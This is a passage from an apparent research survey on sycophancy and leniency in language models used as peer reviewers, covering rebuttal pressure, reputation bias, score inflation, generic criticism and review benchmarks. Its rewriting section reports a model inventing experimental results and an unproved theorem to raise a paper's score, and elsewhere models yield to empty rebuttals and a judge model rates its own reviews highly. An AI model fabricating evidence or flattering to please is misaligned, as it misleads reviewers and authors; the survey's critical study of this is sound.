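The prompts also reduced accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge. Llama's fell from 57.0% to 35.9% with the reflective prompt, and Qwen's fell from 67.9% to 52.4% with the assertive prompt. Zeroing the targeted weights largely preserved such abilities, but it didn't reduce average positivity in either model. The steering direction and the targeted weights both came from factual questions, so their failure here fits the finding by Vennemeyer and colleagues that agreement and praise are separable inside models.

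### Rebuttals and reputations

In peer review, authors can pressure reviewers directly by replying to their reviews. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how AI reviewers respond, using 100 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, 25 from each of the conference's four outcomes, which ranged from rejection to the most prestigious kind of presentation. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 scored each paper from 0 to 10. The researchers then answered the models' criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. In a separate test, they added a sentence to the instructions attributing the paper to either a world-leading laboratory or a lesser-known institution.

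| Average change in score (95% confidence interval) | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident rebuttal without evidence | +0.42 (0.35 to 0.48) | +0.65 (0.58 to 0.71) |
| World-leading laboratory | +0.21 (0.12 to 0.29) | +0.29 (0.21 to 0.38) |
| Lesser-known institution | −0.85 (−0.97 to −0.74) | −0.59 (−0.70 to −0.47) |

The rise after the rebuttal is hard to defend as reasonable updating. Almost any author would confidently deny a criticism, so a denial is weak evidence that the reviewer has misread something. Older models also changed their answers under much weaker pressure. When Sharma and colleagues responded to answers with little more than "Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 changed its answer 86% of the time.

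Wang and colleagues did not compare the empty rebuttal with one that contained evidence, so their result doesn't show whether the models can tell the two apart. They also don't report having the models score the paper a second time without a rebuttal, and rescoring alone might have raised some scores.

The institution labels tested something slightly different, because they indicate the authors' reputation rather than what the user wants to hear. An institution's standing may be some evidence of quality, but many conferences hide authors' identities from reviewers so that reputation can't influence the decision. With Gemini 2.5, the penalty for a lesser-known institution was about four times the bonus for a famous one, and with GPT-5.1 it was twice the bonus. An author who mentions a lesser-known institution when asking for feedback might therefore get a harsher assessment.

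Rewriting the paper's main claims in more cautious language also lowered the average score, by 0.52 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.26 with GPT-5.1. Reward models similarly penalized correct answers that began with an expression of doubt.

All these shifts are smaller than the leniency GPT-5 showed without any cue in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, but they could still determine whether a borderline paper is accepted.

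### What developers report

Developers now report on sycophancy in system cards, which describe a new model and its test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5* card reports significant advances in minimising sycophancy. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists prevalence scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering.

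In its 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, which praised moral reasoning freely. "Wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction, became slightly more common. Tracking both is sensible because a model could score low on sycophancy by discouraging everyone.

Both companies have since released newer models. These results also describe sycophancy in general, and progress on that doesn't guarantee frank comments on a draft. GPT-5.4-mini failed the feedback test even though it is newer than GPT-5.

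### Whether people would call it sycophancy

Most of these tests use language models or fixed formulas to detect sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that the word describes an attempt to win a person's approval, but none of the measurements they reviewed covered how people perceived the model's behaviour. One study used human raters, but only to judge the model's overall performance. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers who don't measure perception use a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias". They also note that studies define sycophancy differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

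An experiment in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) gives some support to this objection. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote human comments on people's behaviour to engage more openly with the other person's view while keeping the same verdict, even when it was "You're in the wrong". An automated measure of social sycophancy, which covers traits such as emotional validation and indirect language, rated the rewrites as substantially more sycophantic than the originals. A measure like this might also rate the kind version of the bird paper's tuning criticism as more sycophantic than the curt one. The original feedback test has a similar weakness.

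*Sycophantic Praise* offers a partial reply. The researchers showed a set of responses to two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience. The teachers received a definition of praise but no training in the method. Their agreement with each other on which responses contained excessive praise was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45.

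The formula also worked fairly well on the teachers' judgments, which were not used to set its constants. When a teacher had labelled only one of two responses excessive, the formula scored the excessive one higher about 84% of the time. GPT-5.4 did this about 70% of the time when asked to judge sycophancy directly. So people outside the research team can recognise excessive praise, although they disagree about many cases.

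However, the teachers were judging praise given to someone else. People may be less likely to notice flattery when they receive it themselves, as Cheng and colleagues' live chats suggest, so a test that relied on users' own perceptions could miss the flattery that convinces them.

Li and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether the response got worse, not on whether anyone felt flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take a similar approach in SycoDrift, their test of agreement in conversation. They label each user claim for validity, stakes and how open the question is, so that the grader can separate appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim the model should have corrected.

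## Model reviews compared with expert reviews

Researchers can also give a model papers that experts have already reviewed and compare the two sets of reviews. The comparison can show whether the model scores the same work higher than experts do, whether its reviews of different papers are too similar, and which weaknesses it leaves out. The prompts usually don't hint at what the user wants to hear, so these comparisons measure leniency and generic criticism rather than feedback sycophancy.

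Comparisons of model and expert reviews can't show what caused a difference. A model may overrate a paper because its training rewarded praise, or because the prompt described the rating scale loosely or left out part of the paper. Fichtl and colleagues, for instance, showed each model at most five of a paper's figures. The comparisons also can't settle who is right when a model and an expert disagree, because experts agree so little with each other. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared 112,180 pairs of scores that two reviewers had given the same ICLR 2026 paper. The correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

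### Scores for good and weak papers

A lenient model could still be useful if it ranked papers correctly, since an editor could subtract a few points from every score. To check this, Fichtl and colleagues split their 50 ICLR submissions by the conference's decision.

| Reviewer | Average score, 21 accepted papers | Average score, 29 rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.53 |
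| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.03 |

GPT-5 reproduced a little over half of the gap in the human scores, and its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score. Scores from Qwen3 and Llama would be almost useless to an editor, because both models gave nearly every paper an 8. The test somewhat favours the human reviewers, because the conference based its decisions partly on their scores.

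The models and the human reviewers used slightly different scales, so the exact size of the models' leniency is uncertain. In the models' prompt, 7 meant "accept", whereas on the ICLR 2026 scale 8 means accept and 6 means marginally above the threshold. But 4 is just below acceptance on both scales, so the average human score of 4.3 was close to a borderline rejection, while GPT-5's average of 6.8 was close to a clear acceptance on the scale it was given.

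Telling models to be strict did not make them as strict as human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to keep "incredibly high standards" when reviewing 60 ICLR papers. The models gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers.

GPT-5 did better in a larger test. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, had five models write 11,000 reviews of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. They measured agreement on the scores with Krippendorff's alpha:

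α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement among human reviewers of the same papers was low, with an alpha of 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. Adding GPT-5 to the human panels raised alpha only slightly, to 0.36 and 0.26. Adding DeepSeek-V3 lowered it to 0.14 and 0.12, largely because that model gave most papers an 8.

A reviewer who scored every paper 2.5 points above the panel would have lowered alpha, so GPT-5 was probably less lenient here than in the study by Fichtl and colleagues. This may be because the prompt gave the models the exact rating labels each conference used that year. Żurawicki and colleagues also compared each model's scores under two differently worded prompts. GPT-5's two sets of scores agreed well for ICLR papers (0.76) and moderately for NeurIPS papers (0.47). For the other four models, agreement was near zero or negative, so the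 prompt's wording affected their scores more than the paper did.

### Praise and criticism in the text

Leniency also appears in what a review discusses. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, compared 6,495 expert reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with reviews that five models wrote of the same papers. They kept only papers on which the experts largely agreed, then sorted them into good, borderline and weak. A program counted the scientific entities in each review, such as methods, tasks, metrics and materials.

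GPT-4o's weakness sections contained 59.42% fewer entities than the experts' did. The experts' weakness sections contained 50% more entities for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o's contained only 5.7% more. In the strengths sections for good ICLR 2025 papers, GPT-4o's reviews contained 15.74% more entities than the experts' reviews. Disagreement among experts is unlikely to explain these results, because the study excluded the papers they disagreed about most.

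The entity count is a rough measure of depth. The bird paper's tuning criticism would score higher than a request for more datasets, but the false comment about test forests would score just as high as the tuning criticism. Longer sections also tend to name more entities. The five models are now old, and newer ones write much more criticism. On the 2025 papers in *PRAIB*, GPT-5 listed an average of 10.2 weaknesses and 7.7 strengths per review, while human reviewers listed 5.6 weaknesses and 3.7 strengths.

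The balance between praise and criticism varies by model. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, human reviewers mentioned 2.3 weaknesses for every strength, and GPT-5 mentioned 1.6. Qwen3 and Llama mentioned fewer weaknesses than strengths. Nobody had asked the models to recommend acceptance in their written comments, but 47 of Llama's 50 ICLR reviews contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". Such phrases also appeared in 21 of Qwen3's reviews, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of the 192 human reviews.

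Fichtl and colleagues also searched for stock phrases, such as calls for more analysis of "hyperparameter sensitivity" (how much results depend on training settings). Each phrase appeared in 9 to 37 of Llama's 50 reviews, 2 to 24 of Qwen3's and at most 8 of GPT-5's. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews. The prompt had told the models to keep only their least generic points, but this did not stop Llama or Qwen3 from using stock phrases. However, the human reviews were much shorter, so stock phrases were less likely to appear in them.

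Llama 4 Scout gave the most extreme praise, ending one review of a *Nature Communications* paper with 64 consecutive short, complimentary sentences, including "The study will improve clinical practice." Five of its 31 reviews for that journal broke down similarly. Llama was a weaker model whose longer responses had consistently become repetitive during development, so this failure is weak evidence about the other models.

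### References to the paper

A model can avoid generic criticism by pointing to particular parts of the paper. Żurawicki and colleagues counted references to items such as figures, tables, sections and equations. They also used another model to classify whether each review engaged with the paper's mathematics. The table adds the number of references per 1,000 words, calculated from the averages. OpenReviewer is a small model specialised for reviewing.

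| Reviewer | Words per review | References per review | References per 1,000 words | Reviews that engage with the mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 532 | 2.26 | 4.2 | 43% |
| OpenReviewer | 678 | 2.77 | 4.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,120 | 4.96 | 4.4 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 1,449 | 2.47 | 1.7 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 637 | 0.84 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 898 | 0.74 | 0.8 | 33% |

GPT-5 referred to the paper under review slightly more often per review than human reviewers did, but less than half as often relative to review length. For many papers, it discussed the mathematics when the human reviewers had not. Those comments could cover points the human reviewers missed, or equations that didn't matter to the decision.

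The same version of GPT-5 averaged about 113 references per review in the study by Fichtl and colleagues, compared with 1.3 for human reviewers. Although those reviews were longer and the two studies counted slightly different things, the most likely explanation is the prompt, which asked models to cite section titles and figure and table numbers. Llama received the same instruction and averaged 0.4 references. Reference counts depend heavily on both the prompt and the model.

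### High marks for poorly calibrated reviews

Fichtl and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge the quality of each review, with access to the full paper. The criteria closely resembled those in the NeurIPS questionnaire that Goldberg and colleagues used, and the overall score ran from 1 to 7.

| Author of the review | ICLR | *Nature Communications* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
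| Llama 4 Scout | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Human | 3.5 | 4.6 |

By this measure, Qwen3's reviews of ICLR papers were far better than the experts' reviews, even though the scores it gave barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. The judge rewarded reviews that looked thorough and gave specific advice, but a review can do both without reaching a sensible verdict. The judge, GPT-5, also rated its own reviews, and gave all of its ICLR reviews full marks for understanding, coverage, evidence and constructiveness. Human reviews scored higher than those of all three models only on conciseness.

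### How many of the experts' criticisms models find

Researchers measure what models miss by calculating the share of human criticisms that also appear in a model's review. The results depend heavily on how strictly they match the two. Żurawicki and colleagues used a small model, Gemma 3 12B, to match criticisms and found that GPT-5's reviews covered 93% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Fichtl and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, and told it to match only criticisms that made the same specific point. They found that GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the human criticisms of ICLR papers. The two studies also used different sets of papers, but the sets probably didn't differ enough to explain such a large gap.

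Comparisons within a study are more informative. A single human reviewer covered 27% of the criticisms that other reviewers raised about the same ICLR paper, about half as many as GPT-5 did. But GPT-5's reviews contained far more criticisms. When Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the number of weaknesses a human reviewer typically raised, averaging over all possible selections, GPT-5's advantage largely disappeared.

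GPT-5 covered a larger share of the important human criticisms than of the minor ones. Across both venues, it covered 46% of the criticisms that the analysis classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of those classed as minor. Llama covered only 22% of the essential criticisms, and Qwen3 26%.

In *PRAIB*, the models covered an average of 89% of the strengths that people mentioned and 79% of the weaknesses. Strengths are easier to match, so the gap doesn't necessarily show a bias towards praise. Fichtl and colleagues left strengths out of their measure of coverage because one broad compliment from Llama matched six separate human comments.

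### Experts grade individual criticisms

Measuring the overlap between model and expert reviews can't show whether a criticism that no expert raised is a mistake or a real discovery. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The 82 papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. The journals' reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest.

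The models read the original manuscripts and could open supplementary files, inspect the authors' code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, which the researchers blocked. Each model could raise up to five criticisms of a paper and had to support them with quotations.

The scientists graded every criticism for correctness, which meant deciding whether the problem existed and whether the reviewer had stated it clearly. They graded correct criticisms for significance, giving 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if the problem was marginal, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left the criticism out. If a criticism scored at least 1, they also judged whether its evidence was sufficient. Kim and colleagues called a criticism fully positive if it was correct, scored 2 and had sufficient evidence.

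Under this scheme, the false comment about the bird paper's test forests would fail on correctness, even if it cited Table 2 well. A request for more datasets might be correct but would probably lose marks on significance.

For each paper, the scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewers. The table shows averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
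|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong or unclear more often than the top-rated human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of fully positive criticisms than the top-rated human (p = 0.009). Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on this measure, and all three models scored higher than the lowest-rated human.

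The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models. Human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine criticisms, which often included small corrections that lowered their share of significant points. The top-rated humans received 544 fully positive grades and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many good criticisms from the best human reviewer, along with more minor ones.

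The models' advantage also depends mainly on significance, the quality on which the scientists agreed least. When two scientists graded the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its significance 60% of the time. The scientists judged the models less favourably when they rated whole reviews. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases, compared with 32.1% for Claude and 30.3% for Gemini.

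The scientists' written comments help explain the errors. Of 260 comments about the models' weaknesses, 54 were about ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but the expert explained that CERN keeps that material internal and doesn't expect authors to share it. Another 46 comments were about excessive demands, and 37 were about claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude, for example, said that an air-quality paper had ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper included a procedure for correcting it.

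The models' main strength was checking things that people often skip. The scientists praised the models' checks of statistics and methods in 45 comments and their checks of code in 28. In one case, GPT-5.2 compared a paper's equations with its code and showed that readers couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had used. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long.

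The complaints about harshness are compatible with the evidence of leniency. Kim and colleagues asked the models only for criticisms, not for an overall score or a list of strengths, so a model had no opportunity to praise a weak paper. Every paper in the study was also later published. The study shows that models can criticise well when asked only to criticise, but it didn't test whether they would recommend rejection when they should.

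### Different kinds of criticism

Human reviewers and models also differ in what they criticize. In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) compared 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions with reviews of the same papers by Gemma 3 27B. They classified a weakness as higher-order if it concerned the paper's ideas, contribution or limitations rather than missing facts or details of procedure. Of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, 45.1% were higher-order, compared with 37.9% of those Gemma raised.

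Gemma's reviews included explicit reasons for criticisms more often than human reviews did, and a larger share of the questions in Gemma's reviews required authors to connect several parts of the paper. Human reviewers' questions more often guided revision. For the bird paper, a Gemma review would be more likely to include a question about how the recordings, the training method and the results fit together, while a human reviewer would be somewhat more likely to suggest tuning the baseline.

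The researchers then wrote a prompt that stressed the concerns of expert reviewers, such as a paper's importance and whether its evidence supported its claims, and tested it on 600 papers. The prompt mostly made Gemma's criticism more elaborate and didn't bring its priorities much closer to those of experts. Gemma's score for how fully it argued its criticisms rose from 1.77 to 2.96 on a five-point scale, further above the human score of 1.58. The share of higher-order criticisms rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, still below the human figure of 44.6%. The share of questions that guided revision fell from 36.4% to 30.7%, further below the human figure of 43.7%.

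Gemma also classified the comments in the main analysis, but it matched human auditors on only 65% of judgments about whether a criticism gave reasons, compared with 89% for Qwen3 32B. Most of the main differences remained when the researchers used Qwen3 instead to write or classify the reviews. The results describe what reviewers emphasise, and a criticism of a paper's ideas isn't necessarily more useful than one about a procedure.

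Fichtl and colleagues found a different pattern when they looked at weaknesses instead of questions. Models attached a recommendation to at least 97% of the weaknesses they raised, while human reviewers did so for 69%. About 30% of the models' recommendations called for new experiments, compared with 21% of the human reviewers'. Human reviewers more often asked for clarifications or changes to the text, which take less work.

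### Reviews that resemble one another

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper partly because different reviewers notice different things. Reviews from different models vary less. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism with those from other reviewers of the same paper and used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the two were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two different models matched, compared with about 3% of pairs from two people.

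Review length explains part of this sevenfold gap. Longer reviews create many more pairs of criticisms, so the share of pairs that match falls even if each criticism is just as likely to have a counterpart. After adjusting for average review length, each criticism from one model matched roughly 0.9 criticisms in another model's review, while each criticism from one person matched about 0.3 in another person's, which is about a threefold difference.

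Adding a single model to a group of human reviewers still helped. No human reviewer had made about 26% of the models' criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct. But replacing all the human reviewers with models would lose many criticisms. Together, the three models made only 46% of the human criticisms, although they commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of them.

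Baumann and colleagues measured sameness in the text itself. They used a language model to represent each review as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and wording, then compared pairs of vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two reviews' vectors, and it equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. When the researchers included only weaknesses and questions, the averages were 0.835 for AI reviews and 0.658 for human reviews. This gap is wider, so shared summaries of the paper don't explain the difference.

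Reviews of different papers should have less in common. Human reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.470, compared with 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. Claude used the words "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers. That question could be useful if it named a particular difficulty, but it is easy to ask about almost any method.

These reviews all came from one fixed prompt, which makes them more alike. Detection software classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received as fully AI-generated. Their average similarity across papers was 0.486, only slightly higher than the 0.467 for the other reviews, and no stock phrase appeared in more than 0.8% of a sample of the AI-generated reviews. People using different models and prompts therefore seem to produce more varied reviews, but a conference that ran its own AI reviewer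 would probably use a single prompt, as the experiment did.

Reviews with similar text can still differ in judgment, but the models' scores also agreed more than the human reviewers' scores did. The correlation between GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores was 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers of the same 60 papers. The models may judge papers more consistently, or they may share mistakes that averaging their scores wouldn't remove.

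### Higher scores after automatic rewriting

Baumann and colleagues then tested whether an author could raise a model's score without doing more research. They gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 a paper and an AI review of it, and asked the model to rewrite the paper to get the highest possible score. The rewriting model couldn't run experiments, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 60 papers, four rewriting prompts and three AI reviewers, the average score rose by 0.45 points on the ten-point scale.

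On average, the rewriting added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", to each paper and removed about 29. It also added about 34 emphatic words, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. Hedging alone probably didn't raise the scores, since more cautious claims lowered scores in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as cosmetic, but they found exceptions when they inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least one point. Most changes in these papers were stylistic, although one new version reported accuracy figures for an invented experiment, and another added a theorem without a proof. Part of the gain may therefore have come from false evidence, which is less excusable than a stylistic change and more difficult for a reviewer to detect from the manuscript alone.

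Some rewriting may also have made papers clearer, which could justify a slightly higher score. No experts scored the new versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been harder to influence. The padding experiment at NeurIPS suggests people can also reward text that adds nothing.

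## Scoring criteria: grounding, validity and constructive tone

A review can earn a high overall mark for looking thorough and polite even if its verdict is too kind, as Qwen3's reviews did when GPT-5 judged them. Scoring each quality separately makes it easier to see where the marks come from. *REVIEWGROUNDER* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ReviewBench, a benchmark of about 1,300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

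### How ReviewBench scores a review

ReviewBench has eight general criteria, based on the reviewing guidelines of three machine-learning conferences. They cover whether a review describes the paper's contribution accurately, interprets its results correctly, discusses its comparisons with other work, supports criticisms with evidence, states them clearly, covers all the main parts of the paper, keeps a constructive tone, and avoids false or contradictory claims.

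For each paper, one language model merges the human reviews into a single reference review. Another model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, uses the paper, the reference review and the general criteria to turn each criterion into a checklist for that paper. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a paper on compressing language models. To meet the evidence checklist for that paper, complaints about computing requirements or missing experiments should cite particular equations, figures or tables.

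GPT-OSS-120B then scores the review under test. On each of the first seven criteria, a review gets 2 for meeting all or nearly all of the points on the checklist, 1 for meeting at least half, and 0 for meeting none or for making a serious error on that criterion. The rules don't cover a review that meets some of the points but fewer than half. The eighth criterion deducts one point for mild false claims and two for severe or repeated ones. The maximum total across all eight is 14.

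Two of the criteria are especially relevant to over-agreeable feedback. Evidence-Based Critique, which is close to grounding, measures whether criticisms rest on verifiable content, such as a section, equation or table, rather than on vague impressions. Constructive Tone measures whether a review keeps a "professional, constructive, and improvement-oriented tone, rather than being dismissive or discouraging".

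Suppose a review of the bird paper contains only the false comment about test forests. If the judge detects that Section 3 contradicts the comment, the review should get 0 for evidence and −2 for false claims. It would also get 2 for tone, which cancels the largest penalty the benchmark can give for false claims.

### A criterion that nearly every system satisfies

Li and colleagues also built ReviewGrounder, a reviewing system in which a small model trained on human reviews writes a draft. GPT-OSS-120B then searches for related papers, checks the draft's account of the method and experiments, and combines everything into a final review. The table compares ReviewGrounder with three general-purpose models and two models trained to write reviews, CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer. The last column is calculated from the scores.

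| System | Evidence (0 to 2) | Tone (0 to 2) | False claims (−2 to 0) | Total | Tone as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer-70B | 0.011 | 1.848 | −0.641 | 3.52 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 1.984 | −0.123 | 4.58 | 43% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.107 | 1.999 | −0.040 | 7.66 | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.144 | 1.999 | −0.146 | 7.80 | 26% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 0.353 | 1.993 | −0.192 | 7.90 | 25% |
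| ReviewGrounder | 1.483 | 1.999 | −0.125 | 10.77 | 19% |

Across the 13 systems in the full comparison, tone scores ranged from 1.66 to 2.00. Evidence scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 for the twelve baselines, while ReviewGrounder scored 1.48.

GPT-4o's total, with the criteria in the order given above and each score rounded to three decimal places, is

1.197 + 0.104 + 0.030 + 0.002 + 1.050 + 0.332 + 1.984 − 0.123 = 4.576

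Tone therefore supplies 1.984 of GPT-4o's 4.576 points, or 43%, more than any other criterion. The evidence score of 0.0024 amounts to about three points across 1,300 papers.

Tone does little to distinguish the systems because nearly all of them satisfy it. ReviewGrounder's total is 6.19 points higher than GPT-4o's, and tone accounts for only 0.015 of that lead. If the benchmark dropped tone, the ranking of the 13 systems would stay the same, but the relative gaps would grow because tone adds almost two points to every total. ReviewGrounder's score is 135% higher than GPT-4o's with tone included and 238% higher without it.

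A tone criterion would still be useful for catching a hostile reviewer, but as defined, it penalises dismissiveness and not flattery. For example, "A superb paper. The results will transform the field" is neither dismissive nor discouraging. A strict judge might object that this praise isn't aimed at improvement, and the checklist for the compression paper does include a balance between strengths and criticism. But that item could lower the score of a frank review of a paper with few strengths.

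Other benchmarks are one-sided in the same way. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) scores each comment's tone from 0 to 2 according to whether the language is professional and encouraging. This criterion penalises hostility but not undeserved praise.

The false-claims column also shows why grounding and validity need separate scores. Li and colleagues write that ReviewGrounder beats every baseline on every criterion, but its penalty for false claims was about three times as large as GPT-4.1's. ReviewGrounder makes many more specific claims, so it has more chances to be wrong, and the score doesn't adjust for that. Its reviews are much better grounded than GPT-4.1's, but they aren't more accurate by this measure.

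### A model that marks its own work

GPT-OSS-120B writes the checklists, scores the reviews and runs most of ReviewGrounder, the winning system. ReviewGrounder doesn't receive the checklists for individual papers, but the prompt for its final stage names all eight general criteria and requires every major criticism to cite a section, table, equation or short quotation. The baselines apparently had no such instructions.

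ReviewGrounder's evidence score may therefore partly measure how well it follows an instruction to cite. Such instructions can greatly increase the number of citations. GPT-5 averaged about 113 references per review when Fichtl and colleagues asked for them and about 2.5 in *PRAIB*.

The result depends on the model as well as the instructions. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the evidence score fell from 1.48 to 0.15 and the total fell to 6.59, while tone stayed at 1.99. The larger model may be better at finding evidence, or it may write the kind of review that it also scores highly when used as the judge. Scoring the same reviews with an unrelated model would help separate these explanations.

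The researchers also didn't test a version without the list of criteria in the final prompt, or report how GPT-OSS-120B performs when it reviews papers on its own. It is therefore unclear how much the separate stages add to what the model could do with a good prompt.

Li and colleagues compared the automated scores with those of experts, who used the general criteria to rate ReviewGrounder's reviews of 120 papers. The experts' total scores had a correlation of 0.895 with GPT-OSS-120B's, and the average difference was small, so the model probably wasn't inflating the scores of these reviews. But because the experts rated only ReviewGrounder's reviews, the study can't show whether the model marked the baselines too harshly, or whether experts would prefer ReviewGrounder's reviews to the baselines'.

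The benchmark also has measures that don't depend on a model's judgments. ReviewGrounder's verdict matched the conference's decision 68% or 69% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 67% for DeepReviewer-14B. Its overall ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.86 points on average, compared with 0.90 for DeepReviewer-14B. These leads are far smaller than the lead in rubric scores, partly because the final prompt tells the model to leave the draft's scores and decision alone unless the revised text clearly contradicts them. ReviewGrounder can thus add evidence to a review without reassessing its verdict, so a lenient verdict could easily remain unchanged and look better supported.

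### Where human graders disagree

People also find some of these qualities hard to judge. Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues studied this in *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (2025) with RevUtil, a dataset of 1,430 comments from reviews at machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Three people scored each comment from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities that Şahinuç and colleagues later used to test automated judges.

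The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa (κ). Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The weighted form squares the gap between two scores, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap.

| Quality | What it measures | κ, all comments | κ, comments where at least two graders gave the same score |
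|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Whether the authors would know what to do | 0.614 | 0.718 |
| Grounding and specificity | Whether the authors can tell which part of the paper has a problem, and what it is | 0.435 | 0.517 |
| Verifiability | Whether the comment supports its claims with reasoning, common knowledge or references | 0.495 | 0.665 |
| Helpfulness | The comment's overall value to the authors | 0.511 | 0.664 |

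Ordinary readers would probably agree less than the three graders did. Sadallah and colleagues tested 48 people and kept the two whose scores best matched the researchers' own, and the third grader was one of the researchers.

Agreement was lowest for grounding, and the disputed comments were often close to generic. The researchers give the example "The method is only tested on two datasets". Some graders thought the paper's authors could tell which part this referred to, and others didn't. If trained graders can't agree on such comments, small differences in grounding scores mean little.

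A yes-or-no test might be easier to apply. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) counts a criticism as specific only if it names a concrete element of the paper, such as a section, dataset, baseline or number. It counts a criticism as generic if a reviewer could paste it into a review of most papers in the field. But the comment about two datasets arguably meets both descriptions, because it contains a number and would fit many reviews.

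RevUtil's graders scored the comments without seeing the papers, so a high score for verifiability means a comment offers support for its claim, not that the claim is true. One of the researchers' examples of a comment worth 4 out of 5 says that a statistical analysis looks wrong because its p-values don't match standard thresholds, but nobody could tell from the comment alone whether that was correct. The false comment about the bird paper's forests would probably get top marks for grounding and actionability.

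Sadallah and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full paper when it scored 100 comments. Its scores then matched the human scores less well, except on verifiability. The human graders hadn't read the paper, so this doesn't show that reading it is unhelpful.

The researchers also planned to score politeness but dropped it because nearly all the human comments were appropriate. Politeness scores would therefore have done little to distinguish the comments, just as tone did little to distinguish the systems in ReviewBench.

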